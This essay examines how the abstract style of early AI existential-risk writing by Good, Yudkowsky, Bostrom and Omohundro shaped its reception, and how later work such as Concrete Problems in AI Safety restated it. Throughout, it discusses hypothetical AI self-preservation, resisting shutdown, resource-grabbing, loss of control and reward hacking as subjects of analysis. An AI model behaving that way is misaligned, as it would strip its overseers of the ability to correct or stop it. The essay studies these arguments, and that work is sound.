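# How the abstract style of early AI risk writing shaped its public reception

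## The early arguments and the question of their style

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Between about 2000 and 2014, a handful of authors built the modern case for worrying about it. No machine of that period could cause such harm. The authors instead argued in an abstract style, from thought experiments and properties that any goal-seeking agent would have, without naming a particular system, date or event. Concrete communication, by contrast, makes a claim through a named system, a measurable problem, a specific scenario or an event that happened. AI researchers at first received the claims coolly. It is unclear how much the style contributed, because the claims were also extreme, their authors were mostly outsiders, some readers had a stake in the answer,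 and the machines of the day were weak.

### Who wrote, and for whom

The root idea comes from a 1965 paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" by the British mathematician Irving John Good, published in the serial *Advances in Computers*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the non-profit Singularity Institute, was written for "the academic and futurist communities" and is nearly as long as a book, with a glossary of more than forty pages. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote for small scholarly audiences, first in a 2003 volume from an institute for systems research and cybernetics and then in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, before reaching a wider public with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro addressed people who were trying to build general-purpose AI. He presented *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro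 2007) at their first conference, in Memphis in March 2008. Apart from the 2014 book, none of this work was written for newspapers or ministries.

### The argument in outline

Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any human at all such activities could design a better machine than itself, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" in a passage that History of Information reproduces in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

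In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses about how a superintelligent machine would behave. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent, however clever or dull, could have almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and does not include wisdom or kindness. A machine could be superb at planning and have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom thought this would hold even if there were objective moral facts, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He also noted that the thesis concerns which minds are logically possible and does not imply that any given goal would be easy to build in.

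The second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes such a machine partly predictable. Some intermediate aims would raise the chance of reaching almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Omohundro had described such aims earlier, calling them "drives". The transcript published as Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates the idea with a chess robot. Once switched off, the robot plays no more chess, so by its own scoring being switched off leads to one of the worst outcomes. Bostrom granted that "drive" was short and evocative but objected that it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, yet nobody would call that a drive.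 His own term, "convergent instrumental values", is more exact but much harder for a newcomer to understand.

The remaining steps lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot readily stop. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct them roughly as follows:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold.
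2. A powerful machine therefore ends up with a goal slightly or badly different from the one its makers meant.
3. The makers notice and try to switch it off or change the goal.
4. By instrumental convergence the machine has reason to resist both, and if it has already gone through an intelligence explosion, it can out-plan them.

The paperclip maximizer, the best-known illustration of this, takes up very little space in the paper that first presented it. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones. A superintelligence could have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Some pages later, a programming team creates such a machine by mistake, and it turns first the Earth and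 then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. (Yudkowsky later drew a different lesson from the story, according to GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*.) Bostrom gave no date or mechanism, and described the whole paper as a "cartoonish sketch". The paper ended by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) identifies gaps in the argument. One concerns the word "goal-directed", which can describe anything from a thermostat to an agent that consistently maximizes a single quantity. Only a system close to the second kind would have reason to seize every resource it could, and buyers of AI may well prefer systems that do a job without maximizing in this way. Another gap concerns how far an AI's values would differ from human ones. Grace observed that image generators trained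 on photographs of faces do not leave out the nose, and AI might learn human values about as well. A reader in 2008 who sensed either gap and dismissed the argument was responding to its content. The style may still have played a part, since a general term like "goal-directed" makes such gaps easy for both author and reader to miss.

### Five features that go by one name

The word "abstract" covers five features of the early texts that can vary independently: general wording, technical jargon, remoteness in time, an extreme conclusion, and the lack of an example. The first sentence in this table, about an invented incident with an invented robot, has none of these features, and each later row adds one.

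| Feature added | The sentence |
|---|---|
| None | Last spring a chess robot blocked the hand that reached for its off switch; within a year another may do the same and spoil a match. |
| Abstract wording | Last spring a chess robot blocked the hand that reached for its off switch; within a year another machine with a goal may resist whatever would keep it from that goal, at a small cost to others. |
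| Jargon | Last spring a chess robot blocked the hand that reached for its off switch; within a year another may exhibit instrumentally convergent self-preservation and spoil a match. |
| Remoteness in time | Last spring a chess robot blocked the hand that reached for its off switch; within a century another may do the same and spoil a match. |
| Extreme conclusion | Last spring a chess robot blocked the hand that reached for its off switch; within a year another may do the same and bring about human extinction. |
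| No example | Within a year a chess robot may block the hand that reaches for its off switch and spoil a match. |

The sentence about extinction sounds mad. It is as plain, as near in time and as well illustrated as the sentence at the top, so if readers laughed at it, abstraction would not be the reason.

It also shows that the features are not fully independent. The chessboard incident supports the first half of the sentence but not the second, because an event that ends humanity cannot have a precedent. An author with such an extreme conclusion can give examples of the mechanism but not of the outcome. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, conceded that AI was the hardest of the book's risks to discuss, since there were no actuarial statistics for it as there are for asteroid strikes. The lack of precedent is one reason the founding texts were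 written in general terms. It also means that extreme claims and missing examples tend to appear together in real writing, so a simple comparison of texts cannot separate their effects.

Readers' responses occasionally show the effect of one stylistic feature separately from the others. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying on Econlib (2016) to a summary of the orthogonality thesis, agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the neighbouring statements, which spoke of "compact" goals and "moral internalism", too "jargony" to know whether he agreed, though he assumed they meant much the same. Because only the vocabulary differed, and the reader, thesis and occasion were the same, his reply isolates the effect of jargon unusually well. It is still only one economist's response, and the jargon left him undecided rather than hostile.

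Omohundro's experience, by contrast, suggests that plain language was not enough to prevent hostility. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) restated each drive as a single sentence about chess, simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. Yet Omohundro recalled lectures at which members of the audience stood up, red in the face, and screamed that "economics doesn't describe intelligence". His lectures did go beyond simple examples. In the 2008 talk, he moved from the chess robot to expected utility theory, the economists' account of rational choice, and told a room of AI builders that the argument applied to every system they had discussed at the conference, once sufficiently powerful. The people who shouted may have been objecting to the economics or the conclusion, or they may have felt insulted to hear it applied to their own work.

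The paperclip scenario is vivid, since anybody can picture a paperclip, but it is a poor substitute for a real case because nobody expects it to happen. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* introduces it as a doomsday that "does not sound terribly frightening" and calls it "apparently silly". The silliness was partly deliberate. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the goal makes a good example because nobody is likely to build it and because it carries little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

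### What else could explain the cool reception

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, convened leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, reported for it in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Some years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, Selman summed up the mood. The subject needed careful study but no urgent action, and the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed too alarmist. He added that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Selman's summary explains the researchers' views by who was speaking, how much they claimed and what machines could do, and doesn't mention abstract wording. But it is only one chairman's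 summary, and "alarmist" might describe a tone as easily as a conclusion.

If style was the main cause of the arguments' reception, similar readers should respond differently to the same claim in different words, published in the same year and under the same name. If the extremity of the conclusion was the cause, rewording should do little, and readers should become more receptive only when an author softens the outcome, say from extinction to a serious accident. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post, offers some support for the second explanation, or at least for substance over style as the cause. It describes a journalist's article on the dangers of AI as "well written, but I think misguided".

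The ideal way to test whether an author's standing affected the reception of these arguments would be to publish the same text under a different name. Good's paper allows a rough version of that test, because he was well established. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of extinction-level risks, describes him as a Cambridge-trained mathematician, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park and a pioneer of computing. Yet when Yudkowsky looked in January 2006 for major works on AI as a global catastrophic risk, he found none to cite. That near-silence, forty years after Good's paper, suggests that standing alone could not win the idea a hearing. The test is weak, however, because Good barely warned of the danger. He raised it in a proviso at the end of a sentence, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.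 A book excerpt on Bookmate quotes the proviso, while History of Information's quotation stops just before it.

Readers' interests could affect their response in different ways. Researchers have a motive to reject the idea that their work endangers everyone. People who work on present harms, such as bias or fraud, have reason to resent a rival for public attention. Companies may gain, and Swoboda and colleagues describe critics who think that talk of extinction makes AI firms look responsible and reduces the pressure on them to fix the damage they already do. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the related charge that such talk drives hype and investment. Finding that readers of a single text divided according to what they stood to lose would favour this explanation.

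If the early arguments failed to persuade readers because AI was still weak, readers should come to accept them as machines improve, even with the wording unchanged. Selman's account fits that prediction well. But the five years Selman described end at about the time of Bostrom's book, so the machines and the writing about them changed together, and the account can't show which change persuaded readers.

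### Why several kinds of evidence are needed

No single method can isolate one of these five explanations from the other four. Reading the founding texts establishes their content but not their effect. Psychology experiments can isolate the effect of a sentence's wording, but most have used sentences about other subjects. Message tests, which show people different wordings or arguments about AI and measure their reactions, come closest to the ideal experiment, but their participants have lived with capable chatbots, unlike readers in 2008. Surveys track opinion over the years without isolating a cause. News coverage and policy documents show which claims spread and who spread them. Incidents, meaning events outside a staged test in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, are the hardest to interpret, because each one gives writers an example they had lacked and also shows everyone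 else that AI systems have become more powerful.

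## Why the founding texts were written in general terms

Early writers on AI risk sometimes used vivid examples, including a criminal chess robot, a petunia and a monster from a magazine cover, to support arguments about agents with no specified maker, body or date. They had reasons for arguing this way, several of which Yudkowsky published as essays in 2007. The reasons are respectable, but they don't all favour abstraction.

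### One passage from each author

Omohundro opened the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* with a belief he attributed to no one in particular: "One might imagine that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless." He then set out to show that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" will have drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The phrase "sufficiently advanced" doesn't specify how advanced a system must be, and "unless explicitly counteracted" allows that a careful designer might prevent the problem. The claim therefore applies to any sufficiently advanced AI that anyone might build, but it makes no prediction about any machine that existed at the time.

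Omohundro was just as general in his ten-minute Memphis talk, where he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He told the AI builders in the room that he did not care what the goal was, or whether they had made the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He used the example of a chess robot to "ground the discussion". The robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro later explained that he had picked chess because it is simple to understand and seems harmless.

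But a familiar example can mislead. In the Utrecht blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems took the paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have". By 2018, chess programs had been beating world champions for two decades, and none had stolen anything. Omohundro meant a far more powerful machine that happened to play chess, but a reader who sees "chess robot" will picture existing chess computers.

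*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, has more abstract ideas but uses more everyday language. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who talks about AIs is "really talking about minds-in-general". He asked readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map contains nothing familiar. He suggested that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a reader has with a petunia.

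The map is meant to stop readers from reasoning about AI by asking what they would do in its place. Yudkowsky thought this habit almost impossible to suppress, and cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly agreed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once, but when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Other subjects read the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They made the same mistake somewhat less often. If readers humanize even Uncomp, an author has good reason to describe AI with as little character as possible.

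Bostrom wrote in the most general terms. The argument for self-preservation in *The Superintelligent Will* is three sentences long and begins "Suppose that an agent has some final goal". If the goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios an agent that still exists can make success more likely, so it has a reason to try to go on existing. Omohundro had made the same argument about a chess robot. Bostrom dropped the example and weakened the conclusion. Omohundro's robot "will resist being turned off", whereas Bostrom's agent will care about survival "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

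Bostrom pointed out that an artificial agent might not mind losing a particular body, or even a particular copy of itself, because software can copy itself or move to another computer. It would instead have reason to protect its goal, since a successor with the same goal would carry on the work. An abstract description makes this clear, but a reader who pictures a robot beside a switch is likely to miss it, because the robot's body seems to be what is at stake.

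Bostrom did give specific examples, often in footnotes. In one, an agent has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count forever, as long as checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. In another, the sea squirt settles on a rock and digests part of its own brain, which Bostrom compared to the effect of tenure on academics.

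The best-known departure from this abstract style is the fable that opens Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Some sparrows, worn out by nest-building, decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a helper. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Most of the flock flies off to look for an egg anyway, and the few who stay behind discover how hard it is to practise taming without an owl. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. It is short enough to share with someone during an argument. A commenter quoted by Hacker News Books did this in 2018, saying that Bostrom could have written it for that person.

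Bostrom's fable assumes what most needs proving. Readers already know that owls eat sparrows, but nobody in 2014 knew that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and the story gives a doubtful reader no reason to change their mind. The fable is about the order in which to do the work, and Bostrom left the danger itself to the abstract chapters. When asked in the interview *Letter from Utopia* about the readers he had in mind, he described several objectives, including drawing attention to the idea that success in AI would arguably be the most important event in human history. A fable at the front of a difficult book suits that aim well.

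### The cost of detail

*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gave a mathematical reason to distrust detailed forecasts. It described a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People judge a story that includes a cause to be more probable because it sounds more typical of how the world works.

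Suppose that an author gives a 10% chance to the general claim that some AI system will one day do enormous damage against its makers' wishes. The author then decides to make the claim more vivid, and specifies that a private company will have built the system and that it will act by sabotaging power grids. If each detail has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other, the probability of the whole story is

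0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The other 7.5% belongs to stories the author has ruled out, such as the one in which a government built the system. An author who specifies neither the builder nor the method includes all four combinations, at 2.5% each, and so keeps the full 10%. Alignment Forum's *Burdensome Details* states that unspecified details "can be summed over".

Yudkowsky wanted people to feel how each added detail makes a story less probable, and proposed measuring this in bits of "absurdity", with one bit added each time the probability halves. The general claim above has about 3.3 bits, and the details of the power-grid story raise the total to 5.3. He also suggested asking people with detailed forecasts how they know the details. If a futurist describes a nanotechnological arms race that begins after China breaks a treaty, for example, the question is how the futurist knows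 that it will be China.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to details that an author asserts. Someone who writes "for example, it might sabotage power grids" has not claimed that it will, so the example does not make their claim less probable. Details can also inform readers. Some of the forecasters who read about Poland may have realized that an invasion was a more likely cause of a rupture than any they would have thought of on their own, and it would have been reasonable for them to raise their estimate. Experiments are needed to determine whether vivid detail makes readers more likely to believe a claim.

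A greater difficulty for the early authors is that an argument from general premises also works only if all of them are true. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic, counted six premises in Bostrom's case, including that minds much smarter than ours are possible and that an AI would want to improve itself. A reader who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure of all six. At 70% each, the figure falls to 12%. Leaving out specific details such as power grids doesn't change this. If the premises are also vague, the reader can't easily estimate the probability of any of them, and so may never notice how the doubts accumulate.

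### Films, unknown machines and distant readers

In 2007 there were no actual events to report, so the alternative to a thought experiment was a story, and readers already knew many stories about AI. Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains that he would not start from such stories because a novelist has to choose a single line of events and cannot write "I don't know". To show how odd a story would be if it expressed real uncertainty, he wrote a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

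The films also shape what people discuss. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who would win a war between humans and machines, and never asks what kinds of AI are possible or whether there would be a war at all. Bostrom pointed out that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, because they would be no fun to watch. Yudkowsky thought that viewers treat the films as if they were historical cases from some other planet, even though they don't believe them to be true.

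The paperclip machine differs from a film mainly because it is a thought experiment with stated assumptions, so readers can check what follows from them, while a film's outcome depends on what its writers want to happen next. The difference is real but can be hard to see, because an outcome deduced from a machine's goal can also make a fairly good film ending. Bostrom's paper closes with a machine that calculates the digits of pi and cooperates with people until it expects to get more digits by destroying them, at which point its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

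Early writers on AI risk did not know what kind of machine they were writing about. Bostrom listed three ways to predict how a superintelligence would behave. If its designers are competent, we can look at the goal they meant to give it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Otherwise, we can ask which intermediate aims would serve almost any goal. Only the third method works without knowledge of the designers or the design, so writers who relied on it had to write in general terms.

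Yudkowsky's chapter contains a warning about arguing in such general terms. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program computes a particular function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they choose a design they understand. By the same reasoning, an author can say very little about how minds in general will behave. Bostrom kept within this limit by predicting that many agents would seek such things as resources, while denying that anyone could foresee how. Omohundro's claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" is closer to the kind of generalization the chapter warns about.

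Readers also started many steps away from the conclusion. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses "inferential distance" for the number of steps between what an audience already accepts and what a speaker wants it to believe. Yudkowsky guessed that people judge this distance badly because their ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who all shared the same background knowledge. In such a band, he argued, anyone who made a strange claim with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot. The evolutionary explanation is conjecture, but the problem it describes is familiar. A biologist who tells a layman that evolution is "the simplest explanation" thinks this settles the matter, while the layman hears only an interesting remark.

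His advice was to start from something the audience already accepts and to go back further than seems necessary. This helps explain the glossaries and definitions in the early texts, but it doesn't justify their abstraction, because what an audience already accepts is often concrete. The people in Memphis, for example, knew their own programs. Omohundro had only ten minutes, which was too short to fill in the steps between the chess robot and the economics. By his own account, he had expected audiences to say "Oh my goodness, yes, that's an issue". Many instead disputed that his argument applied to "any" system, telling him that it applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones, or only to those built on logic.

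### Karnofsky's charge of vagueness

Holden Karnofsky was a reader the early authors should have been able to win over, because he considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising cause. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and called its case "both wrong and poorly argued". The argument had seemed to him to skip important steps ever since he first heard it. For years he put this down to his own ignorance, and some of the institute's supporters encouraged him to, dismissing his doubts as a layman's misunderstandings. After many conversations, he came to think the institute's arguments were "too vague" to refute properly, because it had never made clear which of several possible answers to his objections it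 would defend.

His main example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores them and shows the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky used it to separate two kinds of software that share their first step:

1. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data.
2. A "tool" then displays the result for a person to consider, while an "agent" carries the action out.

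He argued that almost all software of the time could run as a tool, so people should picture advanced AI the same way by default. Yet the institute's writings and Omohundro's paper seemed to assume that an advanced AI would be an agent. Naming a product exposed this assumption, which the word "system" had hidden.

Karnofsky also objected to the institute's proposed remedy, a mathematical theory of how to give an AI safe goals. He put the chance of disaster from switching on such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory and found no flaw. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that people would be "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiment beforehand.

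Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read the post in draft. He generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the point about tools in the latter group. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was working to fix both kinds of problem. He thus conceded that the institute's writing had failed a patient and sympathetic reader. This is good evidence that communication mattered, but both men identified the fault as a lack of clarity. Karnofsky had not asked for incidents or a dated scenario, and a clear abstract argument that advanced AI would be an agent might have satisfied him.

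Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, and that the right response was security against such people. The objection has held up better than his answer, since companies now build AI agents in large numbers for ordinary commercial reasons, and Google Maps is no longer a good default picture of advanced AI. This does not settle whether those agents maximize anything in the sense the early argument requires.

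### Cegłowski's distrust of a good argument

Cegłowski made almost the opposite complaint, that the case was too persuasive. He made it in a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). In his twenties, he used to listen to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists while driving home at night in Vermont, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade, and he recognized the feeling when he read about superintelligence. He advised looking at strange arguments from the outside as well as on their merits. He gave the example of people in funny robes who come to the door with an ironclad case that a UFO is on its way, and said that their robes should count as evidence too.

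Maciej Cegłowski also objected to Bostrom's argument on its merits, beginning with its "wooly definitions". He said that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing at human beings, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a machine could keep increasing. But to make the idea look silly, he used concrete examples. He quoted Bostrom's description of nanofactories making nerve gas or tiny missiles that "might burgeon forth simultaneously from every square meter of the globe". He then told a version of the argument in which a joke-telling robot improves itself over a weekend until it is so funny that the human race dies laughing. He called this a caricature meant to vaccinate the audience. Bostrom's general argument does not need the nanofactories, which are the sort of burdensome detail that Yudkowsky had warned against, and including them gave Cegłowski his best quotation.

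Cegłowski also criticized the abstraction itself, saying that AI risk is "like string theory for programmers", a phrase that Nielsen (2022) quoted with approval in *Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered this and 21 other points in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI granted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", but argued that how far people can rely on experiment depends on how much harm a failed experiment would do. Anyone can test a theory about sandcastles by building one. A bad aircraft design may kill the test pilot, so designers do more of the work on paper. With existential risks, a full test could itself be the catastrophe, so people have to rely heavily on "abstract argument". The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt later drew a similar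 contrast between philosophical and engineering approaches.

The institute also defended one kind of abstraction, quoting Yudkowsky's advice to describe how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. This assumption makes an idea simple enough to write on a whiteboard, where other people can say "Wrong". A vague claim that machine learning will solve the problem is not definite enough to be mistaken. This seems right, and it is a fair answer to the charge that abstract reasoning is bound to drift away from reality. It is a weaker defence of the texts written in ordinary prose, which were rarely that precise.

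MIRI replied to the point about robes that such reasoning works equally well against strange ideas that are true. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a listener judging from the outside would have laughed at him. This is a good reason for researchers to examine the argument itself, but that is a lot to expect of everyone else. A web developer with an hour to spare cannot check every step from "intelligence" to extinction, and can sensibly give some weight to who is talking and how they behave. Long, general arguments put more readers in this position, so the writers' standing matters more.

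### What "goal-directed" leaves open

MIRI took the complaint about vague definitions to be a charge of equivocation. A writer equivocates by arguing that A implies B and B implies C, so A implies C, while using B in two different senses. MIRI replied that a term can be vague without being ambiguous in this way, and that it knew of no case in which Bostrom had made the mistake.

Grace's point about the word "goal-directed" comes close to being an example, though it concerns the wider argument more than Bostrom's wording. The argument is that useful AI will be goal-directed, and that goal-directed AI will try to take control of everything it can. The first claim is plausible if "goal-directed" is used loosely, but the second is plausible only if it means consistently maximizing some quantity. Someone reading quickly may accept each claim in the sense that makes it plausible and not notice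 that the meaning has changed.

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them, because they would expose it to needless losses. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting fuel. Worse, a rival who charges it a dollar for each move can bring it back to where it started three dollars poorer, and then do it again. To avoid such losses, an agent must put its preferences into a consistent order. Under further conditions, a theorem shows that it then behaves as if it were maximizing a single quantity.

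Bostrom had already described the weak point in this argument. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a rival, or has a policy of refusing bets, loses little by being inconsistent and may save effort, so it has no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. His example of the agent that counts its 32 paperclips for ever doesn't provide one, because that agent is assumed to maximize expected utility. MIRI's reply was more practical. It held that maximization is "easier to specify than laziness" and that companies will profit from systems that solve more problems faster, so researchers who want AI with limited ambitions will have to work out how to build it. This is a reasonable forecast about engineering and business, but it falls well short of a result that holds for agents of any design.

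Grace's objection therefore still holds. General wording did make the gap harder to notice, but mainly where authors wrote loosely. Bostrom's paper is the most abstract of the three and the most careful about this point. A concrete example would not necessarily have made the gap clearer. The chess robot makes the strong sense of "goal" feel natural, because people can easily imagine a robot that cares only about chess, and few ask whether anyone would build one.

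### What happened when the machines changed

General claims are supposed to outlast particular technologies, and the specific technical opinions that occasionally appear in the early texts offer a rough check. Yudkowsky mentioned researchers who had once believed that a neural network would be intelligent if it was trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. He compared their wishful thinking to alchemy, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained by backpropagation. Bostrom remarked that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. Developers of language models have found something closer to the opposite. Training on human writing produces many human-like dispositions without anyone having to specify them, and nobody knows how to make counting sand such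 a model's only final goal.

The broader statements have lasted better. Yudkowsky described a route to disaster in which researchers pile up working algorithms with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works" and trust that the result will be friendly. He named no technique, and the description fits large neural networks well. Cegłowski made the same observation in 2016, that these systems are "fairly opaque after training", but he thought it counted against the danger, since an opaque system has no obvious place to start improving itself. Omohundro allowed that the first builders might leave an AI's goals "buried" in its workings. An author who had based the argument on a particular architecture in 2008 would probably have picked the wrong one, and critics could then have dismissed the whole case.

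That durability also means that no observation of a current system could refute the claim. If an AI system lets people switch it off without a struggle, a defender of *The Basic AI Drives* can always answer that it was not yet "sufficiently advanced", or that its designers had counteracted the drive. Engineers, who are used to finding out whether things work by trying them, had some reason to be impatient with this. It was possible to be more precise without naming a machine. In January 2016, eight years after he had told the builders in Memphis that their chess robots might fight back, Omohundro welcomed a formal model of the drives by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as "a great start" on the rigorous science that he thought the subject needed.

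## How later texts restated the claims in concrete terms

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that their colleagues could start testing straight away. Public debate had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. The researchers avoided these scenarios because they thought accidents could be discussed without them, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They cited two critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

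Olah (2016), who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in a Google blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a "middle way", at a time when some experts believed that talk of superintelligence was harming the field.

Critics of early AI risk writing complained about both its extreme scenarios and its vague wording. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used milder scenarios and more exact wording, so we can't tell from its success which change mattered.

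### An argument about smiley faces

Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had already argued with Yudkowsky in person. Karnofsky called the October 2013 meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept complaining to one another about MIRI's strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky offers "a nice concrete example" in which an AI can at first make people happy only by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it tiles the world with smiley faces.

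Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei found it strange that programmers would build a machine with a detailed model of what makes people smile and then give it such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers had never known its goal and had only seen it produce happiness the last 10,000 times. Steinhardt objected that all these examples looked only at the surface of the AI, and Yudkowsky invited him to specify a deeper design, promising to "break that one, too".

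Amodei and Steinhardt hardly disagreed with Yudkowsky about the orthogonality thesis, the most abstract claim. Amodei accepted that a paperclip maximizer was possible, and expected the whole field would too if someone put it that way. He and Steinhardt objected to a later step in the argument, Yudkowsky's claim that a "big soup of heuristics" could turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. They doubted that the thesis described any machine people were likely to build.

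Yudkowsky had one example much closer to what engineers knew. Bostrom had asked for help with a chapter on machine ethics, and Yudkowsky "really reached" for a near-term problem. He imagined a bank's neural network that turned down applicants with black names even though the bank had barred it from using race. He told the meeting that something like this later happened. He considered the case "extremely crude and basic", though a writer trying to win over engineers might have emphasized it more.

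### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, the objective may be good but impractical to check often, or the system may learn badly even with a good objective. They illustrated their five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The last column of the table below compares each problem with the older arguments.

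| Problem | What the robot might do | The older claim it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster route | A machine that wants only paperclips is indifferent to everything else |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A machine satisfies the letter of a wish, as in the story of King Midas, or seizes control of its own reward |
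| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every decision | People cannot specify everything they want |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | A machine that behaves well while weak may not do so once it is powerful |

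"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" links some of its problems to earlier, more abstract claims. For example, it describes reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading", the older name for a machine that tampers with its own reward. The resemblance to earlier claims is weakest for safe exploration, which already had a large technical literature.

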